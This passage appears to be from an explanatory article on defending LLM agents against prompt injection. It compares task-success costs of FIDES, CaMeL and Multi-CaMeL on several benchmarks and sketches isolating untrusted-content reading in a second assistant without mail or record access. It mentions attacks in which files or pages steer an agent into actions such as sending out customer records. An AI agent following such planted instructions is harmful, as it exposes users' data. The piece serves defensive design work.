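On a simple average, the rules reduced completed tasks from 84% to 50%, even with FIDES. In many of the banking failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two by less than one additional point. The researchers had first added a description of each tool's output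 format, because a program has to handle results that its author has never seen.

Thirteen points is still a lot to give up if the model already resists nearly every known attack, and probably too much for an assistant that only recommends manuals. For one that can e-mail customers' records, a single successful attack may do more harm than many unfinished tasks. David C goes further and suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

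How much a guarantee reduces the system's usefulness also depends on the kind of work. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks whose steps are known in advance from tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. The second kind makes up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Most requests to the support assistant are of the first kind. The assistant looks up the order, finds the procedure, writes a reply and sends it to the address on file. A customer who wants the reply sent elsewhere would first have to change the account record, on a page that checks their identity.

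Some requests will still need an agent that can search manuals and web pages without a fixed plan. The company could give that work to a second assistant that has no mail tool and no access to customer records, as long as everything it passes to the first assistant is labeled "untrusted".
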